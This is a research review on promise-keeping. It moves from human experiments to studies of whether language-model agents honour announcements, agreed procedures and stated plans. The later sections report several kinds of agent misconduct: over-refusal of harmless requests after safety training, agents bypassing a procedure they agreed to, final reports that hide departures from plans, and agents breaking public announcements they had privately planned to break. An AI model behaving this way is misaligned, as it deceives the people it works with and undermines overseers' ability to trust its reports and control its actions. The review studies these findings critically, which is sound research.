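Vanberg concludes that people have a preference for keeping promises as such. His data are also evidence against a simpler explanation, that people who say "I'll roll" do so to stay consistent with their own words. If that were the reason, they should roll for any partner. Yet when deciders were given a new partner who held a promise from someone else, they rolled 54% of the time whether or not they had made a promise themselves, so any effect of making a promise was limited to the person who had received it.

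That pattern may depend on how people communicate. Vanberg's students could each send two messages, and either student might become the one who decides, so they could make a deal. A later experiment in Rome, with 226 students, used his switching method in Charness and Dufwenberg's game, where only B writes, and only once. The table shows how often people who had promised to roll actually rolled.

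| | Own partner | New partner with someone else's promise | New partner with no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way messages (Vanberg) | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| One-way message (Rome) | 74% | 70% | 59% |

In Rome, whether the partner had received a promise mattered, but who had made it made no significant difference. Guilt over disappointed expectations would produce this pattern. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, also found that changing what the recipient could expect changed how often people kept their promises. Both motives are probably real. People may feel bound to a particular person after making a deal, and more concerned about that person's hopes after a one-sided promise.

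The wording of a promise also matters. *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008) replaced the free-form message with a ready-made one containing only a promise, which B could choose to send. Players then behaved much as they had when no messages were allowed. Perhaps a ready-made promise requires so little effort that neither side takes it seriously.

### Signatures and honesty oaths

A form with a line that reads "I declare that this information is true" asks people to make a ready-made promise. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people lie less if they sign at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. The idea was that an early signature brings honesty to mind when people need it. Moving the signature cost nothing, and several government agencies adopted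 the change.

The result did not replicate. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), the five original authors and two colleagues found no effect in five related experiments with 4,559 people. They then preregistered a large, direct replication of the first laboratory experiment, which also failed. In 2021 outside analysts showed that the 2012 paper's field experiment, on car-insurance forms, contained fabricated data. The journal retracted the paper that September, according to Mazar (2023), one of its authors.

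The direct replication asked every participant to sign, either early or late. It therefore shows that moving the signature doesn't help, but it didn't test whether promising to be honest works better than making no promise.

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested that directly. They had 44 researchers propose and select 21 oaths, then randomly assigned 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to one of the oaths or to none. Everyone played an online game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Ten of the oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

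If none of the 21 oaths worked, about one would still look effective by chance, so ten successes are strong evidence that some do. The other 11 may work too, since with roughly 980 people per oath, the study could easily have missed an improvement of 2 or 3 points. The best oath's 8.5-point improvement is probably a slight overestimate, because the best of 21 noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

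Zickfeld and colleagues found little evidence that any conditions made oaths work better or worse, and neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would be most effective. An organization that writes its own pledge should therefore test it before relying on it. The players were strangers in an online game, and a few points of extra honesty there may not carry over to a real tax return, where the sums are larger and people have had time to think up excuses.

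### Money that a smoker can lose

Unlike an oath or a promise, a deposit contract makes a person lose money if he fails. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested one with smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered a randomly chosen group a savings account into which they would pay their own money for six months. At the end they took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed forfeited it to charity.

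Only 11% of the smokers who received the offer signed up, but the whole group that received it, including those who declined, was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the comparison group. If the offer had no effect on those who declined, its effect on those who signed up was about 27 points (3 ÷ 0.11, the same calculation as for the Pennsylvania voting calls).

That is far larger than the effect of any oath in the tax game, although the two aren't strictly comparable, because people willing to bet their savings on quitting are unusually determined. The bank also gave people a surprise test after a year, when nobody had money at stake any longer, and the difference was still there. The penalty seems to have helped some smokers get through the months when most attempts fail.

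The trial had no group that signed the same pledge without a deposit, so it can't show how much of the 27 points came from the money and how much from the pledge, the regular payments or the prospect of a test. The deposit clearly adds a consequence that doesn't depend on the smoker's conscience or on anyone's opinion of him. It also requires a reliable test, a bank to hold the money and a smoker willing to risk it, and nearly nine in ten smokers declined.

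## Promises made by language-model agents

A smoker with a deposit contract loses money if he breaks his word, and someone who lets a colleague down may lose that colleague's trust. A language-model agent that breaks a promise usually faces neither consequence, unless somebody has built one into the system around it. Researchers have recently begun to measure what agents do after making a promise, mostly with games like those economists use to study people. The agents in these studies could always do what they had promised, unlike the chatbots that promised reminders they had no means of sending.

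### Announcements in one-shot games

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine models play six one-shot games in groups of three to five. The prompt gave each model the rules, an action it had supposedly announced in public and the other players' announcements. The model then chose its action in private, with no penalty for departing from its announcement. On average, the models did so in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

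In one of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, five people agree to split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish costs $8 and gives $10 worth of enjoyment, while a cheap one costs $2 and gives $5 worth.

payoff = enjoyment of own dish − total bill ÷ 5

If everyone orders the cheap dish, the bill is $10 and each diner ends up with 5 − 2 = $3. If one diner switches to the expensive dish, the bill rises to $16. That diner gets 10 − 3.20 = $6.80, and the other four get $1.80 each. Switching adds $5 of enjoyment and only $1.20 to the diner's share of the bill, so each diner is better off switching whatever the others do. But if all five switch, each gets only 10 − 8 = $2.

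A diner who announces the cheap dish and then orders the expensive one breaks a promise selfishly. Other broken promises can be harmless or even generous. In a fishing game, three players each catch up to five fish, and if the total exceeds nine, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. Suppose the model has announced two fish and the others four each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is ten and the lake collapses. If the model catches one fish instead, it saves the lake and gets a fish (win-win). If it catches none, it saves the lake but gets nothing (altruistic). If it had announced one fish and then caught two, the lake would have collapsed and everyone, including the model, would have got nothing (sabotaging).

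| Type of departure | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | How often models took it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No gain | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No gain | No better off | 19.3% |

So the 56.6% includes many departures that nobody would complain about. A more basic problem with using it to measure promise-breaking is that the models hadn't promised anything. Shi and colleagues assigned them the announcements so that every model would face the same situations.

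In the Diner's Dilemma, the prompt told GPT-5 that it had announced the cheap dish in half of the scenarios and the expensive dish in the other half. GPT-5 departed from its announcement in exactly half of the scenarios, always selfishly, so it must have ordered the expensive dish every time. In the Public Goods game, where players can contribute up to five tokens to a shared pool, it departed from its announcement 83% of the time. A player who always contributed nothing would have the same rate, because five of the six possible announcements are above zero. These rates depend on which announcements the researchers assigned, so they don't show that GPT-5 weighed a promise and decided to break it.

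In the Public Goods game, Qwen3-30B instead contributed the amount it had supposedly announced, although keeping the tokens would have earned it more. Since the researchers assigned the announcements, this is good evidence that the text changed what the model did. But the model may simply have repeated a number from the prompt.

Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too. This may be true, but the people in Vanberg's experiment were more likely to keep a promise they had made to their partner than one somebody else had made. The prompts also told the models to maximize their payout and didn't mention keeping promises.

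The researchers had GPT-5.1 rate the explanations for 20,428 departures to see whether the models acknowledged what they were doing. About half didn't mention the announcement, and another 4% mentioned it without acknowledging the change. About 30% described the change neutrally, for instance as "reconsidering", and 16% mentioned breaking a promise or discussed the strategic use of announcements. The abstract says that most models broke promises without verbalized awareness, but in the detailed counts only four of the nine models failed to acknowledge the change in more than half of their explanations. The prompt also asked for only brief reasoning, so an omission is weak evidence that the model overlooked the announcement.

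### Private plans and public announcements

In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models write their own announcements. Five agents played each game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it would do and what it would tell the others. The agents then made their announcements in turn and finally chose their actions. The prompt for the final choice repeated the agent's own plan and announcement, so the agent could not have lost track of either.

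How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (fishing) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |

In Weakest Link, the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, so players gain by matching one another and have little reason to mislead. In the El Farol Bar game, an evening out is fun only if fewer than half of the group go. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone suffers unless somebody makes a sacrifice. Shi and colleagues write that the same model ranged from 0% to 98.6% across games, but the 0% is Claude's and the 98.6% is Llama's. Each model's range was still too wide for us to judge from one game how trustworthy its announcements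 are in general.

Where agents broke the most announcements, they had already planned over 90% of the breaches privately. For example, an agent would plan to announce the cheap dish but order the expensive one, and then do so. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it had planned only 4.5% of its breaches.

The researchers call this "premeditation", but they acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision. The planning prompt also had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Still, when the private plan and the public announcement conflicted, the agents usually followed the plan, so they acted consistently with one of their own earlier statements. The plan may have caused the action, or the model may have arrived at the same best move twice.

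Some broken announcements hurt no one. Llama agents playing the Diner's Dilemma with one another broke 98.4% of their announcements by saying they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They earned an average of $2.99, almost the maximum for five diners who all make the same choice. GPT-5.2 agents said they would order the cheap dish, then ordered the expensive one, and earned $2.

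Mixing the models had worse results. One Llama agent among four GPT agents earned an average of $0.82 a round, while the GPT agents earned $2.37. Among four Claude agents, Llama earned $0.02 and the others $2.62. When the other agents announced that they would order the cheap dish, Llama tended to order it, but they then ordered the expensive one. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as binding, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing and bind nobody. Their conclusion can only apply to how Llama responds to other agents' announcements, because Llama broke nearly all of its own when playing with copies of itself.

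### Agreeing to a procedure

People also make promises when they accept instructions about how to do a job. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) examined what an AI system does when an auditor asks it to open each of fifty files individually, but it also has a tool for reading them in a batch. Shin compared how often models said they would follow the procedure with how often their tool-call logs showed that they had. With the default prompt, six models opened none of the files individually in 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and bypassed it in all ten of its sessions.

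The 0% compliance rate depends heavily on the prompt, however. Shin summarizes the default wording as "check these files", which doesn't ask for the files to be checked one at a time. When the prompt mentioned a deadline the next day, average compliance was about 75%. When it explicitly forbade batch reading, the average was about 66%, with Claude at 100% and GPT-4o still at 0%. In another experiment, correcting the model once during a session restored compliance in all 30 sessions.

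Removing the tools that allowed the shortcut raised average compliance from 0% to 75% across three models. Claude and GPT-4o-mini reached 100%, but Llama 3.3 70B reached only 24%. The increase doesn't show that the models became more likely to keep their promises, because an agent without a batch tool has few other ways to read the files. Models also skipped a procedure when there was no batch tool, failing to find and mask personal data before analysing a document in 96% of sessions. However, they followed the procedure in 97% of sessions when it was to record a reason for each decision.

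Shin offers a theorem to explain the gap. It assumes that training rewards only the text a model produces, that the user cares about what the model does, and that the same text can accompany different behaviour. Shin concludes that models trained this way will, on average, promise more than they do.

The assumptions don't support that conclusion. Suppose "I will open each file" earns a reward of 1 whether the model then makes fifty separate calls or one batch call. Training has no reason to prefer the separate calls, but it has no reason to prefer the batch call either. To get from there to a gap, Shin asserts that the model takes the shortcut because it minimizes a "latent cost", which appears nowhere in the reward. One could add a small cost *c* for each tool call:

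reward for opening files individually = 1 − 50*c*

reward for one batch call = 1 − *c*

Training now favors the shortcut, but the reward depends on what the model does, which contradicts the first assumption. The argument therefore shows only that this kind of training can leave a gap. The assumption about text is also out of date for many coding agents, which developers train partly on results such as whether the code passes its tests. But rewarding results doesn't enforce a procedure either, unless something checks the procedure.

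Shin presents this as the first benchmark of whether models follow a prescribed procedure. However, *OctoBench* (2026) had already recorded everything coding agents did and checked it against a list of rules, including on tasks where the final result looked correct.

### Apologies and later cooperation

An apology often includes a promise to do better. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested whether agents keep that promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told two copies of a model how the previous round had supposedly gone. Each copy decided whether to apologize, saw the other's decision and message, and then chose to cooperate or defect.

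GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologized almost every time they had defected and then nearly always cooperated. When Claude Opus 4.8 had defected and the other player had cooperated, it then cooperated in 73% of trials if it apologized and 41% if it didn't. After both players had defected, Mistral Large 3 cooperated less often when it apologized (49% of trials) than when it didn't (94%). It also regularly apologized when it had cooperated and the other player had defected, and usually defected afterwards.

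The agents chose whether to apologize, so these comparisons don't show the effect of apologizing. Comparisons between people who did and didn't promise in Charness and Dufwenberg's game have the same limitation. Some apparent breaches may also have been due to confusion. In one exchange, Claude proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection.

In a second experiment, an agent that apologized could take on some of the other player's penalty points. The table shows what happened after the agent defected against a cooperating partner.

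| Model | Offered compensation | Both players then cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

When Claude apologized without compensation, both players cooperated in 9 of 16 trials, a higher rate than when it gave up points with its apology. The compensation didn't test whether a penalty for breaking a promise works on agents, because Claude lost the points when it apologized, whatever it did next. The smokers in the Philippines, by contrast, got their deposit back if they quit. The transferred points also had no effect on the next round's payoffs, so defecting remained as tempting as before.

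### Appointing a safety lead

The best results so far come from teams in which no agent had to promise anything. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even perfect software would have to treat 27 of them, which would bring the average cost to $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit.

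A team of one manager and eight coders often made worse choices than a single agent running the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and appointed one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Together, these changes brought the teams up to about the level of a single agent. Either change alone helped less consistently.

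Tests by Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that having a safety lead helped because one particular agent had the job. Giving agents an audience, through a group chat or a colleague who had to approve their work, did not reliably help. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety and should fix problems in anyone's part of the code, even though the safety lead received much the same instruction.

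The lead and the document also seem to have worked in different ways. The researchers recorded whether any agent tested the finished software, found that it missed sepsis cases and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each improvement remained after accounting for these three behaviours.

| Change to the team | Improvement in cases caught | Remaining after allowing for the three behaviours |
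|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Both | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

Most of the lead's benefit apparently came from having someone run the finished software and repair it. The document hardly changed that, but Srinivasan and colleagues infer that its text made the coders more cautious in their own parts. So a clear role had a larger effect than the text.

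This division is only an estimate, because the study did not randomly assign which teams tested their software, and the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. In a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models, all of which came from Anthropic.

The experiment also did not test whether a promise would have added anything. Another trial could appoint a safety lead in every team and have half of the leads also post a pledge to the others. If the pledge made no difference, the assignment and the authority would be enough.

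### What could hold an agent to its word

Remembering a promise is the easiest condition to meet. Both game studies showed models the announcement just before they chose, and the models still often did something else. Restoring a promise lost during compaction lets an agent act on it but doesn't give the agent a reason to do so.

A lasting identity can be simple. In the repeated games, each agent had a letter for a name. After every round, the other agents wrote notes on whether it had kept its word, with a trust score from 1 to 5, and the program showed them those notes in the next round. This was enough to carry a reputation through ten rounds, but each new trial began with an empty record. In practice, an operator who can restart an agent under a new name can discard a bad reputation just as easily. A good reputation may also mislead if the developer puts a different model behind the same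 name, since models behaved very differently in the same game.

Reputation could in principle keep the diners honest. Suppose that after one diner breaks a promise to order the cheap dish, the others order expensive dishes in every later round. Breaking the promise then earns $6.80 once and $2 a round afterwards, while keeping it earns $3 a round. With *k* rounds left, including the current one, keeping the promise pays if:

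3*k* > 6.80 + 2(*k* − 1)

This holds when at least five rounds are left. But GPT-5.2 agents broke at least 90% of their announcements in each of the ten rounds. They may have had little reason to consider later rounds, because the prompts for planning and choosing mentioned only earlier ones.

Agents in groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 became more truthful but not more cooperative. In the first round, about 90% of them announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, they openly announced the expensive dish. Their trust scores for one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, but they still earned only $2 a round. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents broke more announcements as the game went on. Shi and colleagues didn't run the games without trust scores, so the effect of reputation is unclear. They also cite a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues in which repeated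 play produced less cooperation when agents kept changing partners.

Reputation also requires someone who can see what the agent did. Shin had nine people judge sessions from the agent's text alone, and the majority failed to recognize any of the 15 sessions in which the agent had followed the procedure. Other models did somewhat better, averaging between 40% and 53% correct, when guessing would give about 33%. The tool-call log made it easy to tell what the agent had done.

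None of these experiments imposed a penalty for breaking a promise. In the Diner's Dilemma, the penalty would have to outweigh the $3.80 that a diner gains by switching dishes:

chance of detection × penalty > $3.80

If the others detect half of the breaches, the penalty has to be more than $7.60. This calculation applies to an agent that tries to maximize its payoff, as agents were prompted to do in these games. A coding agent owns no money and may have no instruction to avoid fines, so a fine would affect its behavior only if its prompt or training gave it a reason to avoid the loss. Otherwise the company that runs the agent would bear the cost, and might then take away the agent's access to the production database.

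## Agents that state a plan or principle before acting

An operator who cannot penalize an agent can still ask it to state its principles before it starts work. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in 5,760 runs with three open-weight models. They were testing whether an agent behaves the same way after its operator replaces the underlying model but keeps the agent's instructions and memories.

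Each run began with a question about how the agent would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. The agent then chose among several options in a workplace scenario, such as a manager pressing it to cut corners. A further message challenged its choice. Another model rated the stated commitment from 1 to 5 and checked whether the final choice followed the policy. The table shows results for agents with their usual stored instructions.

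| Model | Commitment of 4 or 5 | Average commitment | Followed policy under pressure | Committed, then broke policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 4.90 | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 4.94 | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 4.98 | 97.1% | 2.9% |

### A commitment that never varies

A strong commitment tells the operator nothing here, because the agents that later broke the policy made it just as often as the others. Bayes' rule shows why:

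odds of compliance after the statement = odds before × (how often compliers make it ÷ how often violators make it)

Both rates are 100%, so the ratio is 1, and GLM's chance of complying is 93.8% whether or not the operator has read its commitment. If violators had made a strong commitment only half of the time, the ratio would be 2, and a strong commitment would raise the chance of compliance to 96.8%. A weak commitment would then always be followed by a violation.

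The three models' average scores differ slightly and rank in the same order as their compliance, but that would happen by chance one time in six. A more specific question, such as what the policy requires in a particular case, might distinguish the agents better.

When agents' stated goals vary, they can be informative about behaviour. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift, asked agents to state their goal at the end of long investment simulations. The share of runs in which an agent stated the wrong goal was highly correlated with how far its behaviour had drifted. However, these agents answered after acting, so they may have inferred the goal from the record of their actions.

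Kang and colleagues asked for a commitment in every run, so their study can't show whether making one changed what the agents did. They did test the stored instructions by removing them. The instructions were four principles (such as "Rules are non-negotiable") and three invented memories of resisting pressure. These instructions raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points, but the changes for DeepSeek (+1.2) and GLM (−0.2) could easily be chance. A further paragraph, stating that the agent's values remained unchanged after an update, had no clear effect on any model.

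The memories were written in the first person, as in "I declined and explained the regulatory requirement." Gemma could therefore have improved because of their content or because they appeared to describe Gemma's own past.

### Repeating goals and plans during a task

A statement made at the start of a long task may lose influence as the task goes on, so some researchers have tried repeating it. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 attempts by a coding agent to fix software problems, using four models and eight variations of a plan. The standard plan helped the agent fix more problems. Periodic reminders reduced departures from the plan and could improve success further, but a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. The agent was instructed to follow these plans, so the results don't show what happens when an agent writes its own.

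*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) compared two texts inserted between a model's reasoning and its answer. One repeated the user's request, and the other told the model to check that its answer was safe. Long reasoning had made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Both texts made it refuse more often again, and the safety reminder had the larger effect. The repeated request helped even though it contains no promise or principle, so putting relevant text closer to the answer can help by itself.

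Storing a plan also affects whether an agent follows it. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), agents abandoned their own plans at almost every step when researchers removed their stored commitments and changed nothing else. But the agents never completed the task, with or without the commitments, so it is unclear whether following the plans helped.

Other text in the context can also override a stated goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models told to maximize a fictional hedge fund's profits mostly kept to that goal under pressure, but they often abandoned it when their context included the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal.

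Departing from a plan can also be right. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), coding agents built browser games in runs of around a thousand model calls, and a reviewing model checked samples of their work. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but all of the sampled work still served the goal. Typically, most of the unplanned work had been approved after the agent wrote the plan.

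### Planning first or acting first

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that decided one step at a time with agents that first wrote a plan. In a third version, the surrounding program enforced the plan by controlling the order of the work. It could do this in four ways. In the simplest, the agent followed one fixed plan. The table shows how often agents using DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded.

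| Benchmark | No plan | Plan, not enforced | One fixed plan, enforced | Best of the four enforced versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 91.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 58.0% |
| Mind2Web (tasks on websites) | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% |

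Writing a plan made little difference unless the program enforced it. Across three models and four benchmarks, an unenforced plan raised the success rate in six of the 12 combinations and lowered it in the other six, for an average gain of 0.7 points.

Oota and colleagues conclude that the largest gains come from executing the plan properly, citing the rise from 48.0% to 91.8% on ALFWorld. But the version that scored 91.8% wrote several plans, carried out each one and had a judge pick the best attempt, so much of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Enforcing one fixed plan raised success by an average of about 6 points over the 12 combinations, compared with an unenforced plan. Most of that increase came from Gemma 4 26B, and DeepSeek gained nothing on average.

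Without enforcement, agents often departed from their plans. Oota and colleagues report that agents kept the planned steps in order in 22% to 45% of runs on three of the benchmarks, though the detailed results go as low as 12%. Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, Gemma kept to about half of its plans with four or five steps and 5% of those with six or seven. These rates are rough, because two people judging the same runs agreed only modestly on whether the agent had followed its plan.

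*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) also found that the benefits of planning methods were fragile and varied between the four models tested. The most expensive methods cost up to 20 to 30 times as much without improving average success. The paper recommends using software to block impossible actions, the most common kind of failure.

An agent's final report is a poor way to check whether it followed its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans, tool-call logs and final reports from real coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The further the work departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan, though reports in general were no closer to the plan than to the work. A developer who reads only the plan and the report may therefore miss the departures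 that matter most.

### Training a model to recall principles

All of these plans and principles affected the agent through its context. Developers can also train a model to recall principles that aren't in the prompt. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI did this with its early reasoning models. OpenAI put safety rules in the prompt and had a model reason about them before answering. It then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the reasoning and answers. Finally, it used reinforcement learning with a reward model that was given the rules.

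OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted attempts to get around its safety rules better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models, while refusing fewer harmless requests. But o1 differed from those models in many other ways. Even when a model recites a rule and then follows it, the recitation may not be the cause, since the training that taught it to recite the rule also rewarded following it.

Later tests on smaller models were less encouraging. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on safety reasoning from larger ones. The small models learned the style of reasoning but kept some of their original unsafe behaviour. For many of the harmful requests that a model first answered unsafely, more than half of eight sampled answers were safe, so the models could apply the rules but did so unreliably.

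In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested both approaches on the same four models. One inserted a short safety text at the start of the model's reasoning, and the other trained the model on about 1,000 examples of reasoning based on safety policies. Each cell below gives how often the model complied with harmful requests, then how often it refused harmless ones. Lower is better for both.

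| Model | Neither | Inserted safety text | Training on policy reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% | 41.0% / 45.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 30.7% / 49.1% | 39.2% / 49.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 35.8% / 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% | 71.7% / 14.8% |

Ri and colleagues conclude that such methods mostly make models refuse more, whether or not the request is harmful. That is broadly right, although training had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B. The inserted text also seems to have made two models better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The gap between the refusal rates for the two kinds of request grew by 11 points for Qwen and 12 for Olmo, but didn't change for GPT-OSS-20B and shrank by 18 points for Phi-4.

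An agent that states "I will not touch the production database" could become overcautious in the same way, for example by refusing to read the database even when its task requires it. A test of stated principles should therefore include tasks where the cautious choice is wrong.

### When the choice comes before the statement

A stated plan can't cause a choice the model has already made. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would refuse a request, using only the model's internal activity at the first word of its reasoning. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%. Once the model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision.

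The reasoning may still have been useful. Some requests are so clear that a model should recognize them at once, and turning reasoning on changed the usual decision for 3% to 30% of requests, depending on the model and the kind of request.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed individual choices more closely in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, which used gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At many points in its reasoning before a move, the researchers made it choose a direction immediately and recorded the probability of each option.

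The agent's preferred direction changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the agent wrote down its choice. In all but one of these, its preference had settled before the written commitment, typically more than 500 tokens earlier.

Text could still change the choice. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence claiming that the agent's second choice was correct, then had it choose. When the agent had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested direction. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred direction in only 9.6% of cases.

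These results are compatible because a sentence can influence a model that reads it even if the model usually writes such sentences too late to affect the choice. A late statement may also strengthen a preference, since a sentence supporting the agent's current favourite move raised that move's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989. However, the agent had to answer right after the inserted sentence, without further reasoning. The sentences also named a particular move, and a general principle might have much less influence.

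A model may also form its written reasons for a choice only as it writes them. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity matched the kind of action it later wrote was needed, in cases where that statement was wrong. In the untrained model, the two matched in 26% of cases before the reasoning and 40% at the end. In one of the two trained versions, they matched in 51% at both points, so the match does not always increase during reasoning.

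A plan that a coding agent states at the start could still affect what it does, because it makes most of its choices later. When the agent writes "I will not touch the production database", it may not yet have met a problem that it could most easily solve by changing the database. An experiment would have to test whether writing the sentence affects that later choice.

### An experiment with five arms

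The experiment would give agents the same tasks and randomly assign each run to one of five groups, or arms. The arms differ in the text the agent has in its context before it starts:

1. No statement.
2. Neutral text of the same length.
3. A principle from the operator, such as "Do not change the production database without approval."
4. The same words, presented as something the agent wrote earlier.
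5. An if-then plan that the agent writes itself.

The neutral text is necessary because any extra text may affect an agent. Mehta and Datta (2026) tested something close to three of these arms in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*. Partway through a research task, they gave Llama 3.1 70B an instruction to commit to a reasoning strategy, filler text of the same length, or no extra text. The number of steps the agent took varied 28% less between runs with the instruction than with the filler. Compared with no extra text, the reduction was only 15% and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The instruction made the agent somewhat more predictable but did not improve its accuracy, which was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the filler and 92.3% with no extra text.

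The third and fourth arms can follow *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which attributes the same planted opinion to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. The words should stay in the same position and the message should keep the same role, so that only the attribution changes.

Researchers should measure compliance from the log of the agent's actions. They should also choose tasks on which agents often fail, because Kang's agents already complied so often that a statement could hardly have improved their results. The figures below are invented and assume 500 runs in each arm.

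| Text before the task | Compliance (invented) | Change from the row above | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | – | – |
| Neutral text | 71% | +1 point | 2.9 points |
| Operator's principle | 80% | +9 points | 2.7 points |
| Same words, as the agent's own | 82% | +2 points | 2.5 points |
| Agent's own if-then plan | 88% | +6 points | 2.3 points |

The standard error measures how much a difference would typically vary if researchers repeated the experiment. For two arms with *n* runs each and compliance rates of *p* and *q*, it is:

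standard error = √((*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) ÷ *n*)

For 80% and 82%, the standard error of the difference is √((0.16 + 0.1476) ÷ 500), or about 2.5 points. The 2-point authorship effect is smaller than its standard error, and its 95% interval runs from about −3 to +7 points, so the result would be compatible with no effect or a fairly large one. The 9-point content effect is more than three times its standard error, so it would be hard to attribute to chance.

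Researchers would need about 6,000 runs in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 80% and 82%. These calculations treat every run as independent. If researchers run 50 tasks ten times each, runs of the same task will tend to have similar results, so the analysis should compare the arms within each task.

If agents did clearly better with an if-then plan than with a principle, that wouldn't show that writing the plan helped. The plan is more specific, so its content could account for the whole difference. To separate the two effects, researchers could give each agent's plan to another agent as an instruction from the operator, much as Armitage gave some drinkers ready-made plans. The nearest existing test of plans that agents write for themselves is the to-do ledger in PM-Bench. It raised the average score by less than 3 points, but PM-Bench didn't test the effect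 of giving one agent's ledger to another.
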